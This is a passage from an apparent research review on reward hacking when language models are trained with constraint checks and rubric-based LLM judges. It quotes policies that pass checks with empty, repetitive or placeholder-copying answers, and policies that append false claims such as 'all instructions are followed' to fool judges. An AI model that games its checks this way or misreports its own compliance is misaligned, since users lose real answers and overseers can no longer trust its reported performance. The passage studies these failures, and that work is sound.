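where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Moving further from the starting policy stops paying off once K reaches about log M, and log M grows very slowly. The formula fitted their experiments well, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, though, growth in proportion to log M fitted equally well. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

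These formulas describe learned preference models, whose estimates get worse on unfamiliar answers. A program that counts words doesn't have this problem, so there is no particular reason to expect the same curve.

### What a constraint check leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y,

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x).$$

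The left side is high for good answers to the full prompt. On the right, the last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which is best. The first term concerns whether the answer meets the constraint. The second is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. "Antibodies, antibodies." scores high on the first term and very low on the second, because hardly anyone would reply to "Explain how vaccines work" that way.

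A constraint check rewards only the first term. Yoon and colleagues tracked the second during IF-RLVR by measuring each answer's likelihood under the original model, given the request alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-likelihood per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22% before training and 0.3% after it. The average answer also shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

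As with response quality, some of that fall comes from the constraints themselves. Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of quality because repetitive text is very predictable. CALIF, the reward that Yoon and colleagues built from this decomposition, therefore keeps likelihood within a range instead of maximising it.

### Why hard constraints invite hacking

The KL penalty makes up for some of the missing term by favoring answers that the reference policy would give. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty:

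$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

From here on, x is the whole prompt, including any constraint, β is the KL coefficient again, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the training objective for a prompt as

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same for preference models and verifiable rewards.

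If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by exp(1/β) and then rescales. At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so failing answers practically disappear. The passing answers keep their proportions relative to each other, so with a weak penalty the optimal policy is the reference policy with almost all of its failing answers removed.

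Suppose 1% of a reference policy's answers are empty, meaning they have no useful content, and the other 99% are full. Suppose also that 95% of the empty answers pass the check. If 10% of the full answers pass, filtering 10,000 samples leaves 95 empty answers and 990 full ones, so about 9% of the remaining answers are empty. If the constraint is harder and only 1% of the full answers pass, filtering leaves 95 empty answers and 99 full ones, so about 49% are empty.

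| KL coefficient β | Empty answers if full ones pass 10% of the time | Empty answers if full ones pass 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 36.5% |
| 0.1 or lower | about 9% | about 49% |

The coefficients described earlier, from 0.001 to 0.04, all belong in the bottom row. The average reward there is above 0.99 in both columns, so the reward curve would look nearly the same for a policy that answers properly 91% of the time and one that does so 51% of the time.

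Training multiplies the ratio of empty to full answers by the ratio of their pass rates. The starting ratio is 1 to 99, and empty answers pass 9.5 times as often as full ones in the first case and 95 times as often in the second. Hard constraints make hacking more likely because they lower the pass rate of full answers, while empty answers often pass as easily as before. This matches the earlier finding that quality fell most on word-level constraints, which the models had satisfied least often before training. A better reference policy reduces hacking. If only 0.1% of its answers were empty, the share of empty answers after training under the harder constraint would be about 9% instead of 49%.

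The formula gives the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so its optimum is slightly different. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that with pass/fail rewards and a KL penalty, GRPO's success rate still converges to a level above the reference policy's. This rate counts every answer that passes the check, including empty ones.

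Without a KL penalty, the outcome could be worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO in a simplified model with good and bad answers, each with a fixed chance of passing. The share p of bad answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate, σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards and J is the pass rate of good answers minus that of bad ones. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards.

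In the example, J is 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85, so this model predicts that all answers will eventually be empty, even with the easier constraint. The two predictions differ because they rest on opposite assumptions about learning. Rad and colleagues' model fixes the pass rate of full answers at 10%, as if the policy could never learn which ones pass. The filtering formula assumes it learns this perfectly. Real training probably falls between the two, closer to filtering when the constraint is a word limit and closer to takeover when it is a rule about syllables.

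### Three different faults

In the example, the check is right about every answer and the reward still goes wrong. Other failures come from mistakes in the check or from the instruction itself. Asking several people to review a sample of answers can help tell these faults apart:

| Fault | Example with the vaccine prompt | What reviewers would find |
|---|---|---|
| The check errs | The program counts "antibody" as "antibodies" | They agree with each other that the constraint is broken, but the program passes the answer |
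| The check omits part of the goal | "Antibodies, antibodies." passes | They agree that the answer meets the constraints, but rate it as useless |
| The instruction is ambiguous or conflicting | The prompt asks for "a short answer" with "full details" | They disagree with each other about whether the answer complies |

When a checker makes errors, their effect on training depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning, and so did rejecting correct answers in a particular format. Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong, did lasting damage. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct solutions, and accuracy stalled below its normal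 level. When the word was "python", they wrote code and made up its output, and accuracy collapsed.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. They conclude that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the checker's errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), for example, ordinary gaps in programming tests let some wrong code pass, but training did not make such code more common in any of three model families. Judges can have exploitable errors too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) represent these errors as a bias added to the true reward.

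When a check omits part of the goal, such as the content of a response, making the check more accurate doesn't help, because its verdicts are already correct. The reward needs another component that measures the omitted part. Some omissions are harmless, as Skalse and colleagues illustrate with a robot that can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, because no plan can score higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. By that standard, a constraint check is a risky proxy, because it omits the request itself, which usually matters more than a constraint such as word count.

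When an instruction is ambiguous or contains conflicting constraints, the true reward is itself unclear. If a prompt asks for "exactly five numbers", people may disagree about whether "two" counts or only "2" does. The program that computes the reward has to use one reading, and training teaches the policy to follow it. A benchmark that uses the same program will then show high accuracy, while users who had the other reading in mind see failures. If two constraints conflict, no answer can meet both, so an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal. A fractional reward teaches the policy to meet the easier constraint and ignore the other, which may matter more to the user.

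## Models that meet the constraint and neglect the request

Several teams have found that policies trained only on constraint checks often stop answering the request properly. It is less clear how much of this decline in quality is avoidable, because some constraints make a good answer difficult and the quality ratings come from other language models.

### Early examples

The first signs came in 2024, when Tülu 3's developers noticed over-optimised answers to constraint prompts in some runs where the model had moved far from the reference policy.

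Pyatkin and colleagues published an example the following year. The request was a word problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more pots for every yuan it takes off the price. The user asked which price cut gives the highest daily profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained policy repeated the five keywords in bold, over and over, and did no calculation.

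These constraints are odd, but they don't conflict with the request. The best price cut is 19.6 yuan, which gives a profit of 10,404 yuan a day. An answer of 972 words is easily long enough to include the working and the keywords.

To see whether such answers were part of a wider decline, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the model's IFEval and IFBench answers from before and after training. They showed GPT-4.1 each request without its constraints. On both benchmarks, it rated the later answers lower, even though they met more of the constraints.

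The same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model also took several general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | general chat | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | knowledge of many subjects | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | reasoning | 68.7 | 68.9 |

AlpacaEval 2, which compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, shows the fall in chat performance mentioned earlier. The other three scores barely moved, likely in part because those tests check only whether the final answer is right and don't penalize curt replies. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at writing useful replies. A developer who checked for side effects using only mathematics and knowledge tests would have missed most of the damage.

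### One run, step by step

Goldstein and colleagues tracked the decline during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain, the training data released with IFBench. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint in its prompt and 1/256 otherwise. Every ten steps, they sampled 200 answers to held-out validation prompts.

| | Start | Step 180 | Step 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer length, in words | 114 | 28.5 | 18 |
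| Share of answers that score at least 0.8 in fewer than 30 words | – | 28.5% | 38% |

The reward had levelled off at 1.0 by step 180, but the answers kept getting shorter. This is surprising because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward. In validation at step 180, half of the answers had 28 words or fewer, but only 28.5% of all answers were both short and high-scoring, so at least a fifth were short and still failed a constraint. If some training prompts produced similar failures, the policy still had reward to gain on them, even though the overall reward curve looked flat.

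By step 180, some answers consisted of little more than the words that the constraint required. By step 390, the answers also included empty section headings and single phrases repeated at length. One validation prompt asked how many non-negative integer solutions an equation has, and required quotations nested three levels deep. The equation has 1,771 solutions. The policy wrote a long string of numbers in quotation marks, counting up to 427, and received full reward.

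Scores at step 180 give a much milder picture:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | +5.2 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | +16.0 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | +2.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | −1.8 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | −0.8 |

Scores fell by 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench, which use judges to check requirements that include content. These falls are small for a model whose typical answer had lost three-quarters of its length, and the score on LIFT-Bench, which also has content requirements, rose slightly. The policy may have learned to give empty answers mainly to prompts that look like IFTrain's. If so, the damage would be less apparent on other kinds of prompt, whether they come from users or benchmarks. The two losses come from one run on one model, so on their own they are weak evidence of a general decline, and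 the change in answer length is much stronger evidence.

The style of the prompts, rather than the reward, could have caused the collapse in answer length. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues ran a control with similar prompts, where the constraints again applied to the whole answer, but with a reward that included judged content requirements. The answers did not collapse, which supports the idea that the missing content reward caused the original collapse. However, the control is not a perfect match, because all its prompts ask for a document on an encyclopedia topic, and such prompts call for long answers anyway.

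### Five models before and after training

Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison by training Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with reasoning on and off, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The training data had about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints met. The team then tested each model on IFBench three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well the answers served the request.

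Constraint satisfaction rose and quality fell in all five configurations. As the first section reported, constraint satisfaction rose by an average of 18 points, and average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Repeating the tests shows how much the scores vary between samples, but not how much they would vary if the team trained the same model again. Because all five configurations changed in the same direction, one unlucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

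The team also compared answers to the same prompt from before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where the original model had failed the check and the trained one passed, and by 1.26 points where both had passed.

Quality can fall even when the original answer was already acceptable. In one example, a user asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word repeated more than five times. The original model explained the function in three sentences, met the constraint and scored 7 out of 10. After IF-RLVR, the model's entire answer was "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

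Another prompt asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The original Qwen3-1.7B wrote ten sentences about physics and then added, "Every sentence ends with an emoji." After training, it wrote only one sentence about physics but kept the useless one about emojis, and the rating fell from 5 to 2. Training did not reward the model for removing the sentence about emojis or for keeping the other nine about physics.

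Word-level constraints, where quality fell most, also had the largest gains in constraint satisfaction and a marked drop in answer length. Many of these constraints apply to every word, such as a rule that allows only words whose length is a prime number. Each extra word is then another chance to fail. Suppose a policy gets each word right 99% of the time, independently of the others:

| Answer length | Chance of passing |
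|---|---|
| 20 words | 82% |
| 100 words | 37% |
| 300 words | 5% |

This policy can greatly raise its reward by writing less, without improving its choice of words. Learning the rule would also raise the reward, but is probably much harder than learning to write less.

The pattern also appears in OLMo 3, a family of open models with released checkpoints from several stages of training. Yoon and colleagues compared three DPO checkpoints with their RLVR counterparts. In every pair, the RLVR checkpoint satisfied more constraints on IFBench, but its responses were of lower quality. Given the request without the constraints, the DPO checkpoint also assigned lower probability to the RLVR checkpoint's answers than to its own.

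This comparison is less controlled than the team's own training runs. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning included other tasks besides constraint following, and any of them could have contributed to the drop in quality. The three pairs also come from one family, so they are not independent tests. But they show that mixing constraint prompts with other tasks, as developers of real models usually do, doesn't reliably prevent the decline.

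### How policies exploit the checks

Average ratings show that answers got worse, but not how. Guo and colleagues tested for specific shortcuts with "trip wires", which are prompts that each invite a known shortcut. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, and is triggered if the policy copies `<<title>>` instead of writing a title.

They describe four kinds of shortcut, listed in the first four rows of this table. The fifth row lists a shortcut they don't describe.

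| Shortcut | Prompt | Trained policy's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a placeholder | Name Plymouth's basketball team, using at least two placeholders such as [author] | "In [author][of] Plymouth [team] [by] [author]", and more of the same | Guo and colleagues |
| Dummy list entries | Define four musical forms in a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points | The names of the four forms, without definitions | Yoon and colleagues |
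| Repetition | Solve the flower shop problem in at least 972 words, with five keywords | The keywords, over and over | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| Copying section markers | Write a question about a text, in four sections that start with "Section X" | Sections that mostly describe themselves | Guo and colleagues |
| Saying almost nothing | Write a chapter of alternate history with no word used more than four times | "China" | Goldstein and colleagues |

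Many constraints include an example of the required format, and a model can pass easily by copying it. In one case that Guo and colleagues collected, the user asked for the sentiment of a restaurant review, in capital letters, with at least two phrases in italics. The prompt showed the format with the words "ITALIC TEXT" between asterisks. The policy's answer began "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT*" and never gave the sentiment.

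A model can satisfy a prompt that requires many words or keywords by repeating itself, but when a prompt forbids something or sets a maximum, a very short answer is safest. A policy trained on both kinds of constraint can therefore pad some answers and reduce others to one word, so average length may not reveal either shortcut.

To measure how often a policy takes these shortcuts, Guo and colleagues define the macro hack rate as

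$$\mathrm{MHR}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}\Big[\bigvee_{d\in D_x}d\big(x,\,y_\pi(x)\big)\Big].$$

T is the set of trap prompts, y_π(x) is the policy's answer to prompt x, and D_x is the set of patterns that detect shortcuts on that prompt. The term in brackets is 1 if the answer matches at least one pattern and 0 otherwise, so the rate is the share of trap prompts on which the policy took a known shortcut. An answer that copies a placeholder and repeats itself counts only once.

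When the reward came only from scripts, the macro hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 0.657, or about two in three trap prompts. Adding judged criteria for qualities such as style lowered the rate only slightly. The rate stayed high even with a KL penalty when there was no separate check on whether the answer fulfilled the user's intent.

A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0 on IFEval, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83.73 after training with the team's full method, which includes the check. The model trained without the check took more shortcuts, but a developer choosing by IFEval score would have picked it.

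The trip wires are separate from the reward, so training can't teach the policy to avoid them. The prompts are designed to provoke shortcuts, though, so a rate of 0.657 doesn't mean that two-thirds of answers to ordinary prompts are empty. The patterns also miss any shortcut that no one thought of in advance. Answers such as "China" and "config" copy no placeholder and repeat nothing, so a policy could give many of them and still have a low macro hack rate.

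### Is lower quality a fair price for obeying?

Some of the loss comes from the constraints, as the first section explained. Pyatkin and colleagues give another example, a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models ignore the rule and write a normal recipe, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

Some constraints forbid answering the request at all. One IFBench constraint reads, "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." Another requires the model to repeat the request with a different first word and not answer it. At least three of the 29 new constraint types in the training data also require a copy of some text instead of an answer. A model that obeys these constraints will get a very low rating from a judge who sees the request but not the constraint.

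The GPT-4.1 ratings, the OLMo 3 comparison and the average fall from 4.51 to 2.96 don't distinguish this effect from neglect of the request. The fall of 2.05 points on newly passed prompts doesn't either, because on those prompts the model has begun to obey a constraint that it previously broke.

Ratings fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the model passed both before and after training. This is better evidence because the model already obeyed the constraints in those prompts. Constraints that forbid an answer can't explain the fall either, because an original answer that obeyed them would already have had a low rating. Most of the fall therefore looks avoidable.

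The original model may have passed some of these checks by luck. A policy trained to pass them every time may write shorter or simpler answers to reduce the risk of failing. This could account for part of the 1.26 points, but not for an answer like "config", because a full sentence of ordinary length would have met that constraint just as reliably.

If the avoidable loss were the same on newly passed prompts, it would account for 1.26 of the 2.05 points, and the constraints themselves would account for about 0.8. This estimate is rough, since newly passed prompts probably have harder constraints. The model trained with CALIF, the corrected reward that Yoon and colleagues designed, lost only 0.28 points on the prompts it newly passed. But CALIF raised constraint satisfaction less, so those prompts may have been mostly the easier ones.

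The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is also hard to explain as a reasonable trade-off for following constraints better, because its prompts are ordinary user requests without constraints added for the test. The model's responses to those prompts got worse with no offsetting gain.

### Do judges just prefer longer answers?

Trained policies often write much shorter answers, and judges may prefer long ones. This is a reasonable concern with the rating prompt that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote and Yoon and colleagues reused, because its criteria include depth and thorough coverage of the topic. A short, correct answer can lose points even if the user would be happy with it.

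In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B extra reward for text to which the original model assigned high probability. The average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, but the average rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 after ordinary IF-RLVR. Much of the extra text was repetition. So the judge doesn't reward length by itself, but it might still rate a good long answer above an equally good short one.

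The AlpacaEval 2 score includes a correction for length, so the fall from 33.5 to 21.3 is unlikely to be just a penalty for brevity, although no such correction is perfect.

Other results don't help with this question. Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to choose between answers from CALIF and from ordinary IF-RLVR, showing each pair in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and lost 222. Swapping the order removes any preference for the answer that comes first, but CALIF's answers were longer, and the same model had also given the ratings. The word counts from Goldstein and colleagues don't involve a judge, but they don't measure quality either, since a 28-word answer is fine for some requests and useless for others, such as a chapter of history.

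Benchmarks with detailed criteria avoid part of the problem, because their judges check the constraints and specific requirements instead of giving one overall mark. On ComplexBench, scores for usefulness and factual accuracy fell in all five configurations that Yoon and colleagues trained. A long answer may still meet more criteria than a short one, but only if the extra text contains something the user asked for.

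Language models made all these judgments of quality. Human ratings would be most useful for intermediate cases, such as an explanation that has shrunk from 485 tokens to 150 but still covers the main point. Until researchers collect those ratings, the evidence that training can make policies neglect the request is stronger than any estimate of how much users lose on average.

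## Rewards from rubrics and language-model judges

The answer "China" earned full reward because the programs that checked it couldn't check whether it was a chapter of history. A judge with a rubric can check this, which is the main reason developers have adopted rubric rewards. Training on these rewards has raised scores on several instruction-following benchmarks. But a policy can also learn which bad answers its judge accepts, and a rubric that mostly lists things to include can reward long answers that contain more mistakes.

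### The rubric reward

A rubric gives each criterion k a weight w_k. Things the answer should do have positive weights, and things it should avoid have negative ones. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}.$$

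This is the weighted share of criteria on which the answer did the right thing. Here is an invented rubric for the vaccine prompt, applied to the three answers from the first section:

| Criterion | Weight | Full explanation | Explanation without the keyword | "Antibodies, antibodies." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a vaccine prepares the immune system for a germ | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Says why the body copes better with the real germ later | 3 | yes | yes | no |
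| Uses "antibodies" at least twice | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Has at most 40 words | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contains a false medical claim | −1 | no | no | no |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.9** | **0.3** |

With constraint checks alone, the two-word answer scored 1 and the explanation without the keyword scored 0.5. With the rubric, the explanation scores higher. The scores depend on how the criteria are weighted. If all five counted equally, the two-word answer would get 0.6, partly because it contains no false claims.

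Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that adding up points also hides which criteria an answer missed. For example, a full explanation with one false medical claim would score 0.9, the same as an accurate explanation that lacks a keyword. Their method instead estimates an answer's overall quality from the whole pattern of verdicts on the criteria. It scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO across four rubric datasets, most of them medical or scientific.

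A rubric can't penalise errors it doesn't cover. In an example from *Rubric Armor* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer still gets full reward because the rubric covers only the name of the capital.

### Gains on instruction-following benchmarks

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name and a training method, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), which they used to train Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta. People wrote the training prompts, but the method needed far more rubrics than people could write. So the team fine-tuned a second copy of Maverick on a few thousand expert rubrics and had it write the rest. Its rubrics matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.790, up from 0.639 before fine-tuning.

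The judge was a third copy of Maverick. Before it was trained to judge, its verdicts matched human ones with an F1 of 0.515. Training it to imitate experts' written verdicts raised the F1 to 0.656, and reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the experts raised it to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (0.723).

RIFL's main reward is all-or-nothing, not the weighted share above.

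| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single-turn prompts | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, conversations | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge used o3-mini as the judge rather than the training judge, so the policy's gains did not come merely from fitting the training judge's quirks. However, the data company Surge AI supplied the prompts for both training and AdvancedIF, so the two sets may be similar. The gain on MultiChallenge, which another team built, was less than half the gain on AdvancedIF.

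Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, used a smaller dataset with more detailed rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B, in its reasoning mode, on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. Before a criterion was used, the expert who wrote it graded a reference answer by hand and checked that the judge agreed. The expert then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge wrongly counted "his heart" as a violation. The expert fixed this by defining poetic alliteration in the criterion.

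The reward was the share of criteria that GPT-5-mini judged the response to have met. On held-out prompts, training raised the share of criteria the policy met from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost matching the 73.9% of a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that had not had this training. The policy's score rose from 28.2 to 36.6 on AdvancedIF and from 41.1 to 51.2 on MultiChallenge. All the training prompts were single-turn, yet the largest gain was on MultiChallenge's test of remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation, where accuracy rose from 23.6 to 45.7. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one message or several.

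These results come from a single training run. The researchers work at Surge AI, so AdvancedIF is a less independent test than it looks. They checked for reward hacking by reading sample answers from before and after training. They found no systematic decline, but they did not track a reference reward.

The two projects seem to differ on partial credit. When He and colleagues used the share of criteria met as the reward, the model averaged 53.6 on AdvancedIF, compared with 58.1 for an all-or-nothing reward. The model trained with partial credit scored 64.4 on conversations but 49.8 on single-turn prompts, down from 60.7 before training. An equal mix of the two rewards has a published average of 55.7, although its three category scores average 52.8.

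Difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. Maverick already met every criterion on about half of AdvancedIF's prompts. The median prompt in Mehta and colleagues' data has 19 criteria. If Qwen3-4B met each one independently 57.9% of the time, it would meet all 19 about three times in 100,000. The true figure is probably higher, but an all-or-nothing reward would still have given Qwen3-4B little to learn from.

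### Answers that praise themselves

In early RIFL runs, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge sometimes accepted these claims. In one example, a teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy wrote five jokes and noted under most of them which requirements they met. It then revised one joke, repeated the whole set several times and kept stating that everything was in order.

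He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The first requires the answer to be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the second requires it to end with a complete sentence. With these criteria in the reward, the policy wrote the five jokes and stopped. The team reports that this solved the problem, but they published only a comparison of examples and did not report a rate.

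Fine-tuning the judge also seemed to help. Another prompt asked for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original Maverick as judge wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation points, and rewrote it again and again. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote a single invitation without this visible hacking, but still broke the instruction by using ten exclamation points.

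### Measuring how often new reward is wrong

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from medicine and science, not instruction following. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended questions with rubrics and varied only the training judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

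The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Its grades also determine the reference reward, which uses the same formula as the training reward but counts a criterion as met only if all three models grade it as met.

Every 25 training steps, the team tested the policy on 300 prompts in each domain and calculated the exploitation rate:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_{c\in A_t\cap B_t}w_c}{\sum_{c\in A_t}w_c}.$$

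A_t is the set of criteria, across all the test prompts, that the training judge accepts at checkpoint t but rejected at the previous one. B_t is the set that all three panel members reject at checkpoint t, and w_c is the weight of criterion c. The rate is the weighted share of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly accepts criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and all three panel members reject the one with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

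| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak judge's rates are high from the start because the policy met few criteria. Suppose 100 criteria are unmet and the policy learns to meet ten of them. If the judge also wrongly accepts seven of the other 90, then seven of the 17 new credits the judge gives, or 41%, are wrong.

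The exploitation rate can therefore also rise simply because real improvement has stopped, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, so it is best read alongside the reference reward. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and slipped to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher reference rewards, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

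HealthBench, an outside benchmark that scores medical conversations against criteria written by doctors, supports the panel's verdict. The starting model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence between judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with medical rubrics. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

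### What the judges wrongly accept

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong credits from their four main runs. A language model compared the judges' explanations and described why each mistake happened, and the team grouped the descriptions into three failure modes. The examples here are invented to fit the vaccine prompt.

| Failure mode | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly accepts | Share |
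|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the criterion is missing | Mentions antibodies and memory cells | "The body makes antibodies." | 36.0% |
| The judge fills in something unstated | Explains why a later infection is milder | "Vaccines protect you from later infections." | 34.6% |
| The answer is on the topic but makes a different claim | Says that a vaccine contains a harmless piece of a germ | "A vaccine contains medicine against germs." | 29.4% |

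The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were similar for both judges and barely changed during training. This suggests that a better judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds. Splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria should prevent some of the errors in the first row.

All three mistakes could also occur when a judge checks instruction-following constraints, such as "give two reasons and an example of each". Mahmoud and colleagues did not test such prompts, so their percentages may not apply to them.

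### When the judge is right and the answers still get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether an accurate judge is enough by comparing the original model with the policy trained on medical rubrics with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of 500 prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

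The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, whereas with constraint checks, policies learned to write very little. The rubrics help explain the difference, because about 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the criteria for including content to 42.5%, while its score on the criteria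 for avoiding errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The link between rubric design and longer, less accurate answers is a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. HealthBench questions provide some indirect support for the link. When the panel rated the same two models on them, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and answers lengthened less. But the policy had not trained on those questions, so the smaller changes could also mean that its habits carried over only partly.

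The size of the preference also depends on the wording of the prompt. For rating without a rubric, the team told the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but another prompt might have produced a smaller gap. No doctors rated the two sets of answers.

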